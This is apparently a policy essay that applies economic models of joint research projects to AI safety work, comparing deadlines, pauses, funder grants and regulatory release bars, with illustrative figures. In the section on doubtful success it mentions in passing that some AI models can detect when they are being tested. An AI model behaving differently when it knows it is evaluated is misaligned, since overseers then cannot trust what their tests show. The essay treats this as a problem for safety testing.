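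Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down on its own, putting off the main training run of its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the delay is six weeks and that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

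A deadline sets the latest day for finishing the safety work, whereas a slowdown such as a pause sets the earliest day for resuming other work and by itself gives nobody a reason to finish anything. In the earlier example of two laboratories that don't know whether their method exists, they have a 6 per cent chance of finding it in six months at the pace they choose without a deadline, and a 51 per cent chance at full capacity. For a 90-day pause, the figures are 3 and 31 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the length of a pause matters less than the laboratories' incentive to work during it.

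### Hidden effort and shared benefits

Developers can read each other's announcements but see little of each other's work. When Anthropic moves 100 people to safety, its rivals cannot tell what those people do, or how many would have done similar work anyway. Effort on a joint problem would therefore be largely hidden, as Bonatti and Hörner assume.

That could change, because in September Amodei promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The effect on a joint search would depend on whom the evaluators told about each laboratory's effort. If they told the other laboratories, Bonatti and Hörner's model implies that the search would slow down, although Brütt's students did not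 behave that way. If they told a funder who rewarded the work, the search would probably speed up.

It is less clear that developers share the benefit of a safety method equally. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human preferences in 2017, and most leading developers later used it to make their chatbots more helpful and less harmful. A developer that waited for the paper would have got the method free. But the method also helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, and being first to market was very valuable.

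Suppose the example is changed so that a laboratory still gains 1 from its own breakthrough but only b from its rival's. By waiting for its rival, it saves the cost of a success, which averages 0.5 on a feasible project, but receives b instead of 1. It can't gain by waiting if b is 0.5 or less, so each laboratory works as hard as it would alone. If b is 0.8, the laboratories wait, and each starts at 12.5 per cent of capacity, compared with 7.5 per cent when both benefit equally from a breakthrough.

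So free-riding should be worst for safety methods that give their discoverer no commercial lead, such as a way to detect deception that every company would use but no customer would pay for. If a method also improves the product, developers may already be working on it as fast as they can, in which case a deadline would do little. Nobody has measured b for any real method.

Most people who would benefit from a safety breakthrough are outside the laboratories. If the method is worth 1 to each of two laboratories and 8 to everyone else, someone counting all these benefits would keep searching until the chance that the method exists fell to 5 per cent. At their team optimum, the two laboratories would stop at 25 per cent. From the public's point of view, even partners who cooperated perfectly would therefore both give up too early and set their deadline too early.

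### Uncertain feasibility and doubtful success

Some of the planned joint work, such as writing a format for incident reports or a list of qualifications for auditors, can certainly be done if the three companies put in the hours, and they can all see how much of the text is finished. This work resembles the shared database in Georgiadis's model, where a firm deadline alone closed 99 per cent of the gap to the team optimum. The models therefore support a deadline for the standards body's documents more clearly than for anything else the developers might do together. The main obstacle, which Georgiadis leaves out, is that the companies may want different standards.

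The search for a way to control AI systems much smarter than people is a different kind of project. When OpenAI announced its four-year goal in 2023, it said success was not guaranteed. For a search like this, the best deadline in Bonatti and Hörner's model raised the partners' payoff by only about 2 per cent. The deadline can be worth much more to someone who needs the result soon.

Both main models also assume that partners can recognise a success, but a laboratory may not know whether its new safety method works. Tests can reveal that a method fails, but passing them does not prove that it works in every situation, especially because some AI models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose three in ten proposed methods work, and a test passes all of these but also one in five of the others. A method that passes has a 68 per cent chance of working, so almost a third of the announced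 breakthroughs would be false.

A rival company can help by applying its own test. If the two tests make mistakes independently, a method that passes both has a 91 per cent chance of working. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they tested each other's finished models. A rival also has a good reason to look hard for faults. The gain would be smaller if both tests missed the same faults, which is likely when the companies draw on the same research.

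### Reasons to keep a result from rivals

In Campbell and colleagues' model, partners hide a success so that the others will keep working, and they reveal it on the decision date. An AI company may have simpler reasons to hide a safety method. The method can reveal how the company trains its models, or make its product more reliable than a competitor's. A company that hides a method for those reasons does not intend to reveal it on the decision date.

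These two kinds of secrecy have very different effects in the models. A period of silence can be worthwhile if the partners then bring everything they have to a joint decision. But if the result never comes out, rivals repeat the search and their users go without the protection. A deadline could still help with this second kind of secrecy if it came with a duty to disclose, though developers who knew they would have to hand over a valuable method might prefer to look for something else.

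AI companies also have reasons to share their safety research. A serious accident at one company could bring public anger and strict rules on all of them, so each gains when its rivals' models are safe. Developers have even more reason to want news of each other's accidents. The White House's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents, as Stan notes, and the planned standards body would set rules for such reports. Bonatti and Hörner's later work on risky technologies also supports openness about accidents. Incident reports should therefore go out as they come in, rather than all at once on a yearly date.

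### What happens on the date

How hard a firm works at the last moment depends on what it will get if it fails. Let 1 be what a success is worth to it, and w what it gets if the date passes without one. Another unit of effort succeeds with probability p and then gains the firm 1 − w, so the firm works only if

p(1 − w) ≥ c

In the example, p has fallen to 0.66 by the best deadline and c is 0.5, so the laboratories stop working if w exceeds about 0.25. Earlier calculations took w to be zero because the project simply ended. For an AI company, w could have almost any value.

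| If there is no result by the date | w | Return on a unit of effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project ends and the firm gets nothing | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| The firm releases its model anyway, with older safeguards | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| A regulator bars the release, at a loss to the firm | −0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| The same bar, but an unproved claim gets through half the time | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

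The second row describes most of the dates that AI companies face today. A company that can release its product whatever happens has little reason to hurry, even if everyone agrees the date is important. The 30-day US review window is one such date, because the company can launch whatever the agencies find. A fixed pause is another, because it ends on schedule regardless of what the laboratories have achieved.

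A bar on release makes the firm work harder long before the deadline. If each laboratory loses 0.5 when the search fails, both work at full capacity from the first day with a deadline of up to 7.3 months, compared with 4.3 months without this penalty. Their chance of finding the method rises from 41 to 56 per cent. But each laboratory's payoff falls from 0.265 to 0.15, because it incurs the penalty whenever the search fails. A regulator should expect the companies to oppose such a rule even if it works, so their opposition would be little evidence of whether it does.

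The stronger incentive to succeed also gives a firm more reason to fake success. A firm that has found nothing gains 1 − w if its false claim is accepted, the same amount that motivates it to work. If a false claim has a one-in-five chance of being accepted, the attempt is worth 0.02 to a firm that could release its model anyway and 0.30 to one that would otherwise be barred from releasing it. The fine for being caught would have to be fifteen times as large to deter the second firm.

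Weak tests also remove the reason to do the research. In the last row of the table, a firm without a result has an even chance of getting permission, so its expected payoff from failure is 0.25, almost exactly the level at which work stops. The regulator's threat looks as severe as before, but a firm would do about as well spending its last weeks on a persuasive application as on research.

### When a funder sets the date

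The argument that a funder's deadline speeds the work is strongest for independent researchers. A university team whose salaries depend on a grant gets close to nothing when the money ends, so its w is near zero. If several such teams are searching for a method that all of them could use, a firm deadline gives them a reason to start at once.

It would do much less to the AI companies. A fund of $10 million is small compared with what a leading developer spends on training models. A company whose joint grant expires can keep building and selling its products, so its w is high regardless of the fund. A funder who wants the companies' researchers to hurry would need to offer something the companies cannot easily buy, such as an independent finding that their models are safe.

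However, a funder's deadline stops only the safety work. The laboratories in the example usually reach the best deadline without a result, while still thinking that the method probably exists. If the search is for an ordinary product, somebody can resume it later with little harm from the delay. In AI, rival developers continue to build more capable systems after the grant ends, so the safety work may stop just as the need for it grows. Teams that foresee the deadline may also choose problems they can finish in time, as the comparison of medical research grants suggested, leaving nobody to work on the hardest part.

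### When a regulator sets the date

A regulator can control the release of models, which the companies value far more than a grant. If release depends on a result, failure harms everyone who wants to release a model, including developers who never joined the project.

The rule need not have a final date at all. A company that may not release its model until it has the method loses money for as long as it waits, which works like the late penalties in construction. If each laboratory loses d a year in this way, the balance that determines its effort without a deadline becomes

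c × (the other's effort) = r(p − c)/p + d

Each laboratory starts at 7.5 per cent of capacity when d is zero, as before, and at 27.5 per cent when d is 0.1. When d is 0.5, both work at full capacity for the first 8.3 months, which gives them a 60 per cent chance of success by then, and they continue more slowly after that. Under a firm deadline, they had only a 41 per cent chance of success before the search ended. This extension of the model is a theoretical inference, but it suggests that a regulator who can withhold permission would do better to keep withholding it than to close the project on a set day.

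The size of d is uncertain. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which implies that a delay harms them a lot. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay. One movement in a share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news or expecting a short delay. A bar that applied to all companies would also harm each of them less than delaying alone, because none would lose ground to the others. That makes a common slowdown easier to accept, but it weakens the pressure to end it by solving the problem.

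The regulator also has to decide who receives permission. If it judges each company separately, the first to find a method can sell its model while its rival waits, so it has a strong reason to keep the method to itself. Nobody free-rides under this rule, but the partners race each other, and Wu's results suggest that they would work too hard on unpromising approaches.

If the regulator instead lets everyone release as soon as anyone has shared a working method, every company again benefits from any company's discovery, and each can wait for the others. As a compromise, the regulator could require the discoverer to share the method after a head start. In the example, this would remove the temptation to wait if the head start left the rival with no more than half of what the discoverer gets. Choosing the length of the head start would be difficult, and until it ended the rival's users would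 either go without the model or use one that lacked the protection.

The best argument that a regulator's deadline distorts the work is that it rewards companies for passing the test, whatever the test measures. They would concentrate on the faults it can detect and might avoid research that could uncover new ones. They would also press for an easier test, so it matters who writes it. The Straits Times reports that Aiden Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez runs a competitor, so he has an interest in the matter. But if the companies that already have an acceptable method also define what is acceptable, they could keep others out of the market without making any model safer.

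A regulator must also be prepared for the laboratories to fail. In the version of the example where each laboratory loses 0.5 under a bar, they reach the deadline without a breakthrough 44 per cent of the time, even though they work as hard as they can. The regulator would then be holding back finished products for the sake of a method that has little more than an even chance of existing. After the postponements of the EU's rules for high-risk AI, companies might well expect the regulator to back down, and they would then work less hard from the start.

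Finally, a national regulator has no power over companies abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that this matters less than it seems, because slower US progress would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but less convincing for any that can make the advances themselves. Others, including Team Human, a public campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), want the slowdown to be international from the start.

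### When speed matters most

The value of setting a deadline for an uncertain search depends mainly on how soon somebody will need the result. In the example, the best deadline gives a 41 per cent chance of having the method, and an open-ended search takes about 5.7 years to reach the same chance. The deadline therefore gives the better chance only if the method will be needed before then.

| Method needed within | Best deadline | No deadline |
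|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41% | 11% |
| 2 years | 41% | 20% |
| 5.7 years | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years | 41% | 52% |
| 20 years | 41% | 59% |

The 5.7-year figure comes from the invented numbers and is not a forecast for AI. If the laboratories were less patient, they would work faster without a deadline, and the open-ended search would catch up sooner. With twice the discount rate and the same 4.3-month deadline, it would catch up in under three years.

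A slowdown delays the day on which the method is needed, which changes how an open-ended search compares with one that has a deadline. Suppose developers would otherwise need the method in two years. A six-month slowdown raises the open-ended search's chance of success from 20 to 24 per cent, still well below the 41 per cent with a deadline. A ten-year slowdown raises it to 55 per cent, and the deadline then does harm. Amodei's 60 to 90 days and the decade that Kokotajlo and Larsen have in mind therefore call for different rules. The short pause needs a condition that makes companies work during it, whereas the long one mostly needs funding that lasts.

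People disagree so much about the pace of AI that a funder may have to plan for both fast and slow progress. If the method is equally likely to be needed in three years or in fifteen, an open-ended search has a 42 per cent chance of delivering it in time and a search with a deadline has a 41 per cent chance, so the choice hardly matters. A funder who thought the earlier date even slightly more likely would set the deadline. A funder could also divide its money, giving some teams a firm date and letting others continue without one, though the teams without a date would then have another group whose results they could wait for.
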